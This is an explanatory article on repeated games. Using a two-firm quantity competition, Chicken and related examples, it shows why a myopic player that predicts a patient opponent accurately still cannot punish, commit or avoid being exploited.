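# Why accurately modeling a patient opponent does not protect a myopic player

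## What are a patient player and a myopic player, and what does it mean to model one accurately?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results also depend on what others decide. Part of it deals with repeated games, in which the same situation keeps recurring, such as when a shop serves customers every day or a central bank sets interest rates every month. The two sides often differ in how much the future matters to them. The owner of a restaurant in a tourist district hopes to be open in ten years, while most of the guests will never return. Economists call the owner a long-run player and the guest a short-run player. The terms "patient player" and "myopic player" mean the same thing, but they describe more directly how much each side cares about the future.

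A myopic player may know its opponent's aims and plans in full and predict every move correctly. It can still end up with the outcome the opponent prefers, because it uses its predictions only to choose the best reply for the current round. It puts no value on later rounds, so it has no reason to accept a worse result now in order to change the opponent's later behavior. A market with two firms can show this with numbers.

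### The two-firm game

In each round, two firms simultaneously choose how much of an identical good to make. The price is 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing, so a firm's profit is its output times the price. The patient firm can make 4 or 6 units, and the myopic firm can make 3 or 4. If both make 4, the total is 8, the price is 4 and each firm earns 16. The profits in the table are calculated the same way, with the patient firm's listed first.

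| | Myopic firm makes 3 | Myopic firm makes 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient firm makes 4** | 20, 15 | 16, 16 |
| **Patient firm makes 6** | 18, 9 | 12, 8 |

A single round of this kind is the stage game. It is a simplified version of the standard model of quantity competition, which Montagnana presents in *Oligopoly Notes* with a price of a − b(q₁ + q₂) and zero costs. Here a is 12 and b is 1. If the firms could choose any quantity, a firm that expected its rival to produce q units would do best to produce (12 − q)/2. Two firms that both follow this rule end up producing 4 units each. If one firm could commit to its output first and the other could see it, the first would choose 6 and the second would respond with 3. The quantities in the example come from these two outcomes.

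A player's best response is the action that earns it the most in the current round, given what it expects the other player to do. In any single round, the patient firm does better making 4 units than 6, whether its rival makes 3 or 4. If the rival makes 4, the patient firm earns 16 by making 4 and 12 by making 6. If the rival makes 3, it earns 20 by making 4 and 18 by making 6. The myopic firm's best response depends on what it expects the patient firm to make. If it expects 4 units, it should make 4, which earns it 16, rather than 3, which earns it 15. If it expects 6 units, it should make 3, which earns it 9, rather than 4, which earns it 8.

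A one-shot equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium of the stage game, is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other. In a single round, the patient firm always does better with 4 than with 6, and the myopic firm's best response to 4 is 4, so (4,4) is the only one-shot equilibrium. This is still true if the firms can randomize, because the patient firm would never play 6 with positive probability.

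The myopic firm will often be unsure which quantity the other firm will make. Let p be the probability it assigns to 6 units. Making 4 units then earns it 16 − 8p on average, and making 3 earns it 15 − 6p. These are equal at p = 1/2, where both come to 12. The firm prefers 4 units when p is below 1/2 and 3 units when p is above 1/2. The exact value of p doesn't otherwise affect its choice.

The product-choice game, the usual teaching example in this literature, has the same threshold. In the version in *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013), a customer chooses a customized or a standardized product while the firm chooses high or low effort. The customized product is the better buy only if high effort is more likely than not.

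### Patience, myopia and who the myopic player might be

Once the stage game repeats without a known end, a player has to weigh profits that arrive at different times. The discount factor, usually written δ, is the weight from 0 to 1 that it gives to the next round relative to this one. The round after that gets δ², and so on. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990), in *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, write a long-run player's payoff as the expected value of

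(1 − δ) × (g₀ + δg₁ + δ²g₂ + …),

where gₜ is the payoff in round t. The factor in front turns the sum into a weighted average, so that a firm earning 16 in every round has a payoff of 16 for the whole game.

The discount factor also determines how large a future reward a player needs in order to give up payoff today. *Dynamic Incentives in Incompletely Specified Environments* (Carroll, 2021) states the basic principle that a player who forgoes 3 units of payoff today needs a future reward of 3/δ. If the reward comes in the next round, a player with a discount factor of 0.9 needs about 3.3 units, and one with a discount factor of 0.1 needs 30. With a discount factor of zero, no reward is large enough.

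Suppose the patient firm makes 6 units in every round, and the myopic firm answers with 4 in the first round and 3 from then on. The patient firm earns 12 in the first round and 18 in each later one, for a discounted average of 12 + 6δ per round, where δ is its discount factor. This beats the steady 16 it would earn by making 4 units throughout if δ is above two thirds. The average is 17.4 when δ is 0.9 but only 15 when δ is 0.5. Whether the myopic firm would switch so soon depends on what it believes, but the example shows why a patient firm might consider an action that earns it less than another would in every round taken by itself.

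The myopic player has a discount factor of zero. In the model of Fudenberg and colleagues, short-run players maximize their payoff in the current round, and every player sees all earlier play before acting. Myopia in this sense describes a player's preferences, so a myopic player can still have perfect memory and reason without error.

Carroll lists three kinds of participant that fit the description. First, the short-run player may be a different individual in each round. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) introduces the subject with the chain-store game, in which an established firm faces a series of possible competitors, and each decides once whether to enter the market, knowing how the firm treated earlier ones. Second, the short-run player may be a single lasting individual who is completely impatient. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) mentions this reading alongside the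 series of one-period players. Third, there may be a large number of small players in the same role, none of whom can affect the record that others see.

This last group need not be impatient. Celentani and Pesendorfer (1996), in *Reputation in Dynamic Games*, consider a government facing a large population of long-lived households that care about their futures. If one household changes its behavior, the public history stays the same, so the household cannot influence what the government does next and might as well take the best action for the present round. Households act like myopic players in this way only where each round starts afresh. If they build up lasting capital, their choice today depends on the tax rates they expect for years to come, so they have to look ahead even though they still cannot influence the government.

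A myopic player can be either a single impatient player or a sequence of short-run players. The two are interchangeable for predicting how the game will go, and Celentani, Fudenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Maintaining a Reputation Against a Long-Lived Opponent*, treat them as the same thing. They differ in how the harm is distributed. A single impatient player bears all the losses, while each short-run player bears only a small share and did as well as it could in its only round.

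Myopia can also be a matter of degree. Celentani and colleagues suggest interpreting a "less patient" opponent as one of many identical players who take turns, each moving only every Nth round. A player with a discount factor of 0.95 per round who moves only every fiftieth round gives their next turn a weight of about 0.08, so they are close to myopic in this game even though they are not impatient in general.

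### The floor, the ceiling and what counts as exploitation

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff an opponent can hold them to when they best-respond to whatever the opponent does. The myopic firm's minmax payoff is 9, because the most harmful thing the patient firm can do to it is produce 6 units, and the myopic firm's best response is then to produce 3. The patient firm's is 16, because it can always produce 4 units and its rival cannot produce more than 4.

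A player's Stackelberg payoff is the most it can get by committing to an action to which the other side then best-responds. A player is committed to an action if something binds it to take that action, or if others can rely on it to do so, even when another action would give it a higher payoff at that moment. The term comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who wrote in 1934 about markets with a leading firm. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) defines the Stackelberg strategy as the pure strategy to which the long-run player would most like to commit itself. In the two-firm game, the patient firm gets 16 by committing to 4 units and 18 by committing to 6, so its Stackelberg action is 6 and its Stackelberg payoff is 18. The myopic firm then gets 9, which is its minmax payoff.

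That figure assumes a commitment to one fixed quantity. Mailath and Samuelson also define a mixed-action version, in which the player commits to choosing among actions with fixed probabilities. If the patient firm could commit to making 6 units with probability slightly above one half and 4 units otherwise, the myopic firm would still respond with 3. The patient firm's average profit would be close to 19 and the myopic firm's close to 12. At a probability of exactly one half, the myopic firm would do equally well by making 4 units, so the patient firm can get close to 19 but cannot be sure of reaching it.

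Manea proposes a duopoly for comparing the patient player's floor with its Stackelberg payoff. The gap between them is larger when every quantity is allowed than in the trimmed game. A myopic firm that only best-responds never makes more than 6 units, so the patient firm's floor is 9. Its payoff from commitment is 18, as in the trimmed game.

Whether the myopic firm has lost anything at (6,3) depends on the benchmark. It has lost nothing relative to its minmax payoff. The one-shot equilibrium, (4,4), is a more informative benchmark because it is the outcome if the opponent also cares only about the present round, so any departure from it reflects the opponent's stake in the future. A myopic player therefore counts as exploited if it gets less than in the one-shot equilibrium while its opponent gets more. The myopic firm is exploited at (6,3) because it gets 9 instead of 16, while the patient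 firm gets 18 instead of 16.

The two conditions do not both hold at (6,4), where the firms earn 12 and 8. Both firms do badly there, so the result is closer to a price war than to exploitation. Both conditions hold again at (4,3), but only because the myopic firm has misjudged its rival. It earns 15, when the correct reply to 4 units would have earned it 16. Better prediction would prevent that loss but not the one at (6,3), where the myopic firm has already replied correctly.

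Moving second does not always cause a loss of this sort. *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games* (von Stengel, 2010) shows that in symmetric duopolies that meet certain regularity conditions, the follower gets either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. In quantity competition with the demand curve used here, the follower gets 9, compared with 16 in simultaneous play. But in the product-choice game, a patient firm that commits to high effort raises its own payoff from 1 to 2 and the customer's from 1 to 3, so it benefits without exploiting the customer.

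### What an accurate model contains

A player models an opponent accurately when it has correct beliefs about the opponent's goals and whole strategy, and therefore about the probabilities of the opponent's current actions. A player may be right about one of these without being right about the others.

A player's goals are its payoffs and its discount factor. Someone who knew the patient firm's profit table but not its patience would predict 4 units in every round, since 4 is more profitable each time. Knowing the discount factor would correct that error but would not determine the firm's plan. Mailath and Samuelson note that in the product-choice game, even when the firm's goals are fully known, a patient enough firm can earn any payoff from 1 to 2 in equilibrium. So customers who understood those goals perfectly could still face very different conduct.

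The plan is what Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy, a rule that assigns an action, or odds over actions, to every history of play that might occur. They reserve the word "action" for what a player does at one date. Someone who knows the strategy and the history can work out the current action, or its exact odds if the player randomizes, but the history and the current action may not reveal the strategy. For example, one patient firm might always make 6 units, while another makes 6 only if its rival made 3 in the previous round and otherwise makes 4. After a long run of (6,3), both firms will make 6 next, so an observer cannot tell from that run which strategy a firm is using.

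A rival with a stake in later rounds would care a great deal which of the two firms it faced. Against the second firm, making 4 units once would lower its profit in that round from 9 to 8, but it could then earn 16 in each round that followed. The myopic firm makes 3 units against either. Even if it knows the second firm's rule exactly, it has no use for the part that describes how that firm would react.

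Much of the theory relies on this narrowness. Wolitzky points out that a long-run player who keeps taking one action only has to convince its opponents that it will take that action now, not that it is committed to it. Celentani and Pesendorfer make a similar observation about repeated games, where each round starts afresh and a large player has to persuade small players only about the current period. When today's choices carry over into later rounds, as with lasting capital, the large player may have to persuade them about many future periods as well. A player's reputation is the probability that others assign to its being committed to a certain way of playing. A myopic opponent can respond just as a committed player would want while still seriously doubting that the commitment is real.

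When actions are hidden, a model can also be wrong about how the evidence relates to those actions. *The fragility of reputation effects* (Vong 2026) studies customers who see only noisy signs of a firm's effort, and calls their model correctly specified if the possibilities they consider include the true link between effort and signs. Their model is misspecified if they are certain that a committed firm would produce good signs even slightly more often than it really does. A correctly specified model need not be accurate, because the truth may be only one of many possibilities the customers consider. In the two-firm game, each firm sees every past quantity, so this kind of error does not arise, and the myopic firm can model its opponent exactly.

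## Who gains when the myopic player's prediction is correct?

A correct prediction can be worth far more to the opponent than to the player who makes it. Suppose the patient firm in the two-firm game makes 6 units. A myopic firm that foresees this makes 3 units and earns 9, while one that expects 4 units makes 4 itself and earns 8. The correct prediction earns the myopic firm 1 more. The patient firm earns 18 when its rival makes 3 units and 12 when its rival makes 4, so the same prediction earns it 6 more.

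When the patient firm makes 4 units, it does best if its rival expects 6. A myopic firm that correctly expects 4 avoids this bluff and again gains 1, earning 16 instead of 15, while the patient firm gets 16 instead of 20. But if the patient firm really does make 6, the myopic firm gets only 9 even when it predicts correctly, less than the 15 it would have earned by falling for the bluff.

### The argument and its premises

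The general argument has four steps:

1. The myopic player chooses the action that pays most in the current round.
2. Its payoff in that round depends only on its own action and the opponent's action in the same round.
3. Once it knows the odds of the opponent's current actions, nothing else in its model can change its choice. This includes the opponent's goals, patience and later plans.
4. The opponent can work out how the myopic player will respond to each action, and can settle on the action whose response it likes best.

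An accurate myopic player thus lets its opponent choose among predictable outcomes. In the two-firm game, the opponent can earn a profit of 16 by making 4 units or 18 by making 6. Fudenberg and colleagues note that because short-run players don't care about the future, every equilibrium outcome must lie on their best-response curves. The patient player can influence where on those curves the outcome falls.

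A myopic player maximizes its current payoff by definition, but it is an assumption about the game that this payoff depends only on current actions. The assumption fails if today's choices carry over into later rounds, as with lasting capital, or if the myopic player moves first within the round. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the second case with the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual cheating. If the myopic player moves first, it may cooperate because the patient player would punish cheating within the same round. If the two move at the same time, or the myopic player moves second, it cheats in every round, and so the patient player does too.

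Moving first would help the myopic firm, but not enough to end the exploitation. Suppose it sets its output first in each round, and the patient firm's rule is to produce 4 units if the myopic firm produces 3, and 6 if it produces 4. The myopic firm earns 15 by producing 3 units and 8 by producing 4, so it produces 3. Knowing the patient firm's rule now helps it choose, because the patient firm responds within the same round. Still, it earns 15 instead of the 16 it would earn in the one-shot equilibrium, while the patient firm earns 20, its highest profit in the table. The myopic firm reaches this outcome by predicting its rival correctly, whereas with simultaneous moves the firms would reach it only if the myopic firm misjudged its rival.

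If the patient firm carries out its threat and answers 4 units with 6, it earns 12 in that round instead of 16. But if backing down once would lead the myopic firm to make 4 in every later round, keeping to the rule is still worthwhile for the patient firm as long as its discount factor is at least one half.

The rest of the model stops being useful only once the myopic player knows the current odds. The player usually has to infer those odds, and the opponent's profits, patience and past behavior are natural evidence.

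The last step is the most demanding for the patient firm. It has to know its rival's profits well enough to see that the rival will switch to 3 units once it thinks the patient firm is more likely than not to make 6. It also has to be patient enough to make 6 units when 4 would earn more in that round. If it is, a rival that predicts accurately will expect the 6 units.

A player who can commit risks little by being predictable. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) study a leader who commits to probabilities for its actions while the other player best-responds. The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and at least as well as in any correlated equilibrium, where a shared random signal helps the players coordinate.

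Without a binding commitment, the patient firm would find it harder to earn nearly 19 by randomizing than to earn a steady 18. Against a rival that makes 3, it earns 20 when it makes 4 and 18 when it makes 6, so it would be tempted to make 4 every time. Fudenberg and colleagues show that if the other players see only past actions and not the odds behind them, the long-run player is willing to randomize only if a favorable result leads to worse treatment later. This lowers the most it can earn in equilibrium.

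### Three myopic firms

Comparing three kinds of myopic firm shows how the accuracy of a myopic firm's predictions affects the patient firm's incentives. In each case, the patient firm knows which kind it faces.

| Myopic firm | Its output | Patient firm's best output | Myopic firm's profit | Patient firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accurate:** predicts every output correctly | 4 against 4, 3 against 6 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
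| **Stubborn:** expects 4 whatever happens | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| **Bound:** has to make 4 under a contract | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

The stubborn firm's forecast is wrong at first, because the patient firm would have liked to make 6 units. But 6 units would earn the patient firm only 12 against a rival that keeps making 4, so it makes 4 as well and the forecast comes true. The bound firm earns the same 16, though it may understand its rival perfectly. The stubborn and bound firms both benefit because their output doesn't respond to what the patient firm does, and ignorance is only one possible reason for that.

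Even a firm with the opposite fixed belief, that its rival always makes 6, would do better than the accurate firm. This pessimistic firm makes 3 in every round and earns 15, while the patient firm makes 4 and earns 20. The patient firm doesn't make 6 because that is worthwhile only if it changes its rival's output. The accurate firm is the only one that changes its output, and it earns the least. It could imitate the bound firm, but it would earn 1 less in every round in which its rival made 6, and a myopic firm has no reason to accept that loss.

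Ignorance helps the stubborn firm only if the patient firm knows about it. If the patient firm believes its rival predicts accurately, it produces 6 units, and the stubborn firm earns 8, while an accurate firm would earn 9.

The ignorance also has to last. If the patient firm expects its rival to catch on eventually, it may make 6 units anyway, giving up 4 per round until then to gain 2 per round afterward. This is worthwhile if the rival catches on within three rounds at a discount factor of 0.9, or within forty rounds at 0.99.

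### Chicken and the paradox of omniscience

A wrong prediction reduces the myopic firm's payoff by only 1 in any round, but the loss is larger in some other games, such as Chicken. In Chicken, two drivers head toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The table ranks the outcomes for each driver from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the first driver's rank listed first.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
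|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A driver who is certain that the other will swerve goes straight. This stubborn driver gets the best outcome if the other driver knows this and can still turn, but they crash if the other driver is equally stubborn. The crash's rank of 1 can stand for any amount of damage. Damer and Gini (2017) point out in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* that the best response to a wrong prediction can turn out arbitrarily badly.

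Perfect foresight prevents the crash, but it can put the driver who has it at a disadvantage. The political scientist Steven Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience. Suppose the first driver always knows what the second will do, and the second knows this. If the second driver swerves, the first will foresee it and go straight, leaving the second with a 2. If the second driver goes straight, the first will foresee that too and swerve, since a 2 is better than a 1. The second driver therefore goes straight and gets a 4, while the omniscient driver gets a 2.

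Brams, in *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), looks for this pattern among the 78 distinct games in which two players have two actions each and strictly rank the four outcomes. In Chicken and five other games, the ordinary player gets its best outcome and the omniscient player gets a worse one. The paradox requires the ordinary player to know that its opponent is omniscient. In Chicken, a driver who doesn't know that the other can predict their choice might swerve out of caution, and the omniscient driver would then win.

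In Chicken, once the omniscient driver swerves, going straight is the second driver's best response, so the second driver needs no patience to stick with it. The patient firm in the two-firm game does need patience. When the myopic firm makes 3 units, the patient firm would earn more in that round by making 4 units than by making 6, but it makes 6 for the sake of later rounds. Foresight therefore determines which of two one-shot equilibria the drivers reach in Chicken, while in the two-firm game it helps to move the firms away from the only one-shot equilibrium.

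Brams tries to escape the paradox by changing the rules. He lets players move and countermove after their first choice, so that they can think several moves ahead. A myopic player couldn't use that if the countermoves came in later rounds.

Good predictions can also benefit both sides. Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, find eight games in which a sufficiently reliable predictor leads the other player to choose an action that makes both better off than in equilibrium. In one of these games, which models the dispute over Iran's nuclear program, Iran prefers to develop weapons whatever Israel does, and Israel prefers to attack only if Iran develops them. If Israel can predict Iran's choice and Iran knows this, Iran does better to hold back and avoid an attack. Israel gains here because the outcome Iran picks also happens to suit Israel.

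### When information helps and when it hurts

Someone who decides alone can ignore useless information. The teaching site Game Theory 101, citing the statistician David Blackwell, explains that more information therefore never makes such a person worse off. The same is true in a game as long as the opponent's strategy stays fixed.

Suppose the patient firm makes 6 units with probability q, regardless of what its rival knows. A myopic firm that knows q but not the actual output earns an average of 16 − 8q by making 4 units or 15 − 6q by making 3, and it chooses the more profitable option. If it could see the output before choosing, it would earn 9 when the patient firm makes 6 and 16 otherwise, for an average of 16 − 7q. Seeing the output therefore raises its average profit by q when q is below one half and by 1 − q when q is above. This information never hurts the myopic firm, and it adds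 at most half a unit of profit.

If the patient firm knows that its rival will see its output, it chooses a different output. In a single round where the myopic firm can't see that output, both firms produce 4 and the myopic firm earns 16. When it can, the patient firm produces 6 and the myopic firm earns 9. Information that was worth at most 0.5 to the myopic firm against a fixed strategy now lowers its profit by 7. Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues (2014), in *Value of information in noncooperative games*, cite this as a familiar pattern in games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first move hurts the second mover.

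Harm to the informed player is only one possibility. *'I Don't Want to Know !'* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 1997) gives examples in which information benefits everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. In the two-firm game, only the other player benefits. Under certain conditions, these surprises do not arise in zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

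An outsider can exploit such effects by choosing what information to pass on. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study a "maven" who takes no part in a game but has information that matters to the players. They measure the maven's power to manipulate the game by the set of outcomes the maven can make the unique equilibrium by passing on information. In a single round of the two-firm game, an outsider who openly told the myopic firm its rival's output in advance would change the result from (4,4) to (6,3). The patient firm would pay up to 2 for this, and the myopic firm would pay up to 7 to prevent it.

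Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects that such examples compare two different games, one where the player has the information and one where it doesn't. He argues for comparing the two situations within a single larger game with incomplete information. He shows that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if its own information improves and nobody else's changes.

A market with both accurate and stubborn firms helps reconcile the two views. Let r be the share of the patient firm's rivals that are accurate, and suppose the patient firm can't tell them apart, so it chooses one output for all of them. If it makes 4 units, it earns 16 against either kind. If it makes 6, it earns 18 against accurate firms and 12 against stubborn ones. That averages 12 + 6r, which is more than 16 when r is above two thirds. In that case the patient firm makes 6, and accurate rivals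 earn 9 while stubborn ones earn 8. When r is below two thirds, it makes 4 and every rival earns 16.

No single short-run firm is worse off for predicting accurately, given what the patient firm does. But once too many predict accurately, the patient firm switches to 6 units and all the short-run firms lose. A series of short-run players can therefore harm one another by predicting well, even though each is right to do so. A single impatient player whose opponent knows how well it predicts gets the small gain and also bears the large loss.

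Better information can also reduce a player's payoff for a different reason. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) studies global games, in which each player has private and possibly imperfect information about a shared fact, such as the state of the economy. In the only equilibrium, the better-informed player may earn less than its rival because it may be less sure of what the rival will do, even though it knows more about the economy. A myopic player with an accurate model already knows the odds of its opponent's actions, so it doesn't have this problem. It loses because the opponent chooses those odds knowing how the myopic player will respond.

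### Imperfect predictions

Real predictions are sometimes wrong, so the patient firm takes a risk by relying on them. Brams and Kilgour give a method for calculating how reliable they have to be. Suppose the myopic firm forecasts its rival's output correctly with probability p and acts on the forecast. If the patient firm makes 6 units, it earns 18 when the forecast is right and 12 when it is wrong, for an average of 12 + 6p. If it makes 4, it earns 16 when the forecast is right and 20 when it is wrong, for an average of 20 − 4p. Making 6 units therefore earns more on average only if p is above 0.8.

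If the myopic firm predicts with accuracy p, it earns 15 + p on average while the patient firm makes 4 units, and 8 + p once the patient firm switches to 6. Greater accuracy therefore helps the myopic firm a little as long as the patient firm doesn't react. But an increase from 79 to 81 percent makes the patient firm switch, which cuts the myopic firm's average profit from 15.79 to 8.81. Perfect accuracy would raise that profit only to 9.

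One objection is that the myopic firm has already made its forecast by the time the patient firm chooses, and the patient firm earns more from 4 units than from 6 whatever the forecast was. Brams and Kilgour acknowledge a conflict of this kind, which also arises in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already guessed the choice. Repetition makes the conflict less serious for a patient firm because its current choice can affect its rival's later forecasts.

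The calculation also assumes that the myopic firm treats each forecast as correct. A more careful firm would also consider how likely the patient firm was to produce each quantity. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) shows that this can undermine the advantage of moving first when the follower sees the leader's move with a slight chance of error.

In the two-firm game, suppose the myopic firm sees a report of its rival's output that is right 99 percent of the time. If it is certain that the patient firm makes 6 units, it will treat any report of 4 as a mistake and still make 3. The patient firm could then earn 20 by making 4, so it would not keep making 6. In the only equilibrium without randomizing, both firms make 4, and the first-mover advantage disappears.

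In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) reply that this conclusion depends on leaving out randomized strategies. When the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium in which the players randomize and the outcome is close to the one with perfect observation.

The two-firm game also has such an equilibrium. Suppose the patient firm makes 6 units with probability 0.99. A report of 4 is then equally likely to be a correct report of 4 or a mistaken report of 6, so the myopic firm is indifferent between making 3 and making 4. If it makes 4 after about 51 percent of such reports, the patient firm is indifferent between making 4 and making 6, so it has no reason to change its odds. The patient firm earns about 17.97 and the myopic firm about 9.06, nearly the same as with perfect observation.

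Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes the equilibria of Bagwell's own example. When the signal is 99 percent accurate, there are three equilibria: the simultaneous-move outcome, one in which the leader rarely takes the commitment action, and one in which it nearly always does. The last of these exists whenever the signal is at least 75 percent accurate. In the two-firm game the threshold is 80 percent, the same as in the calculation for a firm that takes its forecasts at face value. Below that accuracy, making 6 units doesn't pay even if the rival follows every report.

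*Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the analysis to games with several leaders and followers. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game without noise remains approximately an equilibrium outcome when a little noise is added.

It is less clear which equilibrium players would reach. The selection theory that van Damme and Hurkens use favors the one close to the outcome under perfect observation. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compares several processes by which players might learn or imitate, and only one of them always leads to the leader's preferred outcome. In typical cases, players end up at the simultaneous-move outcome in the long run, even as the noise becomes vanishingly small. But *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports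 an experiment with four versions of a similar game, each with signals of different quality, and finds no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players. A myopic player therefore can't count on a little noise to protect it.

Making observation costly can have a similar effect to making it noisy. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, including quantity competition with a leader, even a small cost of observing the leader removes the value of commitment. A follower who is sure of what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check, so the leader has no reason to keep the commitment. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational and sometimes make mistakes.

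When there are only two quantities to choose from, randomizing can again preserve the patient firm's advantage. Suppose looking costs 0.1, the patient firm makes 6 units 90 percent of the time, and the myopic firm looks half the time and otherwise makes 3 units. Neither firm can then gain by changing its strategy, and the patient firm still earns 18 on average while the myopic firm earns 9.6.

### What accuracy guarantees

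An accurate myopic player can count on an expected payoff of at least its minmax payoff in every round. Write u(a, α) for its expected payoff when it takes action a and the opponent's odds over actions are α. Its minmax payoff v is the lowest value, over all possible α, of the highest u(a, α) it can get by choosing a. The proof takes two lines:

- If the opponent's true odds this round are α*, the player knows them and best-responds, so it earns the highest u(a, α*) available.
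- Since v is the lowest such value over all possible odds, the player earns at least v.

Fudenberg and colleagues use the same reasoning for the long-run player, who can also predict correctly and best-respond in each round. The guarantee applies to the average payoff over the opponent's randomization, not to the payoff in each round. If the patient firm makes 6 units with probability 0.4, the myopic firm's best response is to make 4, which earns it 12.8 on average. In rounds when the patient firm does make 6, the myopic firm earns 8, below its minmax payoff of 9.

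The myopic firm could guarantee the same minimum payoff without any prediction. If it makes 3 units in every round, it earns 15 when the patient firm makes 4 units and 9 when the patient firm makes 6, so it never earns less than 9. Damer and Gini use the term "safety value" for the most a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In two-player games with finitely many actions, the minimax theorem implies that the safety value equals the minmax payoff if players can randomize. Accurate prediction lets a player earn more than its safety value whenever some reply to the opponent's current action earns more. When the patient firm makes 6 units, no reply earns more than 9, so the accurate firm makes 3 units and earns exactly 9.

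## Why can the myopic player neither punish nor commit?

A myopic firm that already replies correctly to 6 units can't raise its profit above 9 by predicting better. It would earn more only if the patient firm cut its output, for example back to 4. The myopic firm controls only its own output. It could make 6 units a bad choice for the patient firm by answering with 4, which lowers the patient firm's profit by 6, but this also lowers its own profit by 1.

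### What it costs to hold out

Take a rival that does care about the future and makes 4 units against 6 until the patient firm gives way. Each round of holding out costs it 1. If the patient firm gives way after k rounds and makes 4 from then on, the rival earns 16 a round instead of 9, a gain of 7 in every later round. Let δ be the rival's own discount factor. Valued from the first round:

- The cost is 1 + δ + … + δᵏ⁻¹ = (1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ).
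- The gain is 7δᵏ + 7δᵏ⁺¹ + … = 7δᵏ/(1 − δ).

The gain is larger when 7δᵏ is more than 1 − δᵏ, which means that δᵏ has to be above 1/8.

| Rival's discount factor | Longest holdout that pays |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 206 rounds |
| 0.9 | 19 rounds |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.1 | none |
| 0 | none |

The calculation assumes that the patient firm gives way and that the rival knows when it will. A patient firm with a much higher discount factor might outlast the rival. But a rival with a discount factor of 0.9 doesn't need to be sure of success. It could try 4 units for one round and go back to 3 if nothing changes. It would risk 1 to win gains with a present value of 63, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 1.6 percent.

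A myopic firm wouldn't resist even if it knew that one round of resistance would make the patient firm back down permanently. Making 4 units would cost it 1 today, and it gives no weight to the 7 it would gain in each later round. If the myopic player is really a series of short-run firms, today's firm would bear the loss while its successors collected the gains.

Punishing the patient firm means answering its 6 units with 4. Committing means being bound in advance to make 4 whatever the patient firm does. Either way, the myopic firm has to be ready to make 4 units in a round in which 3 would earn more, and it benefits only later, when the patient firm changes its behavior. A successful commitment may never lead to a loss, as with the firm bound by a contract. But the patient firm has to believe that the myopic firm would accept the loss if tested, and it knows that a myopic firm would not.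 If the myopic firm announces that it will always make 4, the patient firm can ignore the announcement, make 6, and count on the myopic firm to switch to 3 once it expects this. Because the myopic firm's own preferences can't bind it to making 4, it would need a contract or a rule set by someone else.

The same weakness prevents the myopic firm from rewarding good behavior. At (4,3) the patient firm earns 20 and the myopic firm 15, both more than at (6,3). The patient firm would keep to this bargain, since 4 is its best output against 3. But a myopic firm that expects 4 units breaks the bargain to earn 1 more unit of profit, so a patient firm that understands this has no reason to offer it.

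The rival would need very little foresight to keep the bargain. Suppose the patient firm answered any breach by making 6 units from then on. Breaking the bargain would then earn the rival 1 more today but 6 less in every later round, so a rival with a discount factor of 1/7 or more would keep it.

### The best-response constraint

Fudenberg and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. In every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, short-run players choose best responses in every round, whatever the patient player's discount factor. To see why, suppose an equilibrium required the myopic firm to make 4 units in a round in which it expected the patient firm to make 6. It could earn 1 more in that round by making 3. The patient firm might retaliate later, but the myopic firm cares only about the present round, so it would switch. The original plan was therefore not an equilibrium.

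The theorem also limits what the patient player can earn, because that player's payoff for the whole game is a weighted average of payoffs from rounds in which its opponent best-responds. In the two-firm game, this rules out an equilibrium in which the patient firm makes 6 units for certain and the myopic firm makes 4. Those outputs can still occur if the myopic firm misjudges the patient firm, but making 4 would then be a mistake rather than a deliberate punishment.

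Some actions are even worse for a myopic player because they aren't the best response to anything the opponent might do. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020), which also studies a patient player facing a series of myopic ones, rules out actions that myopic players would never take. Such an action may be the one that would hurt the patient player most. Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate this with the following game, in which the patient player chooses a row and the myopic player a column. The patient player's payoff comes first.

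| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 2 | 2, 3 | −2, −1 |
| **Down** | −1, 2 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |

In a single round, the patient player does at least as well with Up as with Down, whatever the myopic player does. The myopic player's best response to Up is Middle, which gives the patient player 2 and the myopic player 3.

Right is the harshest punishment, because it holds the patient player to −2 whichever row it chooses. An opponent that cared about later rounds might accept −1 for a while, or threaten to, to influence the patient player's behavior. A myopic player never chooses Right, because Left would earn it 2 in the same round. The harshest action it might take is Left, and the patient player can then get 0 by playing Up. The opponent's myopia therefore raises the payoff the patient player can guarantee itself from −2 to 0.

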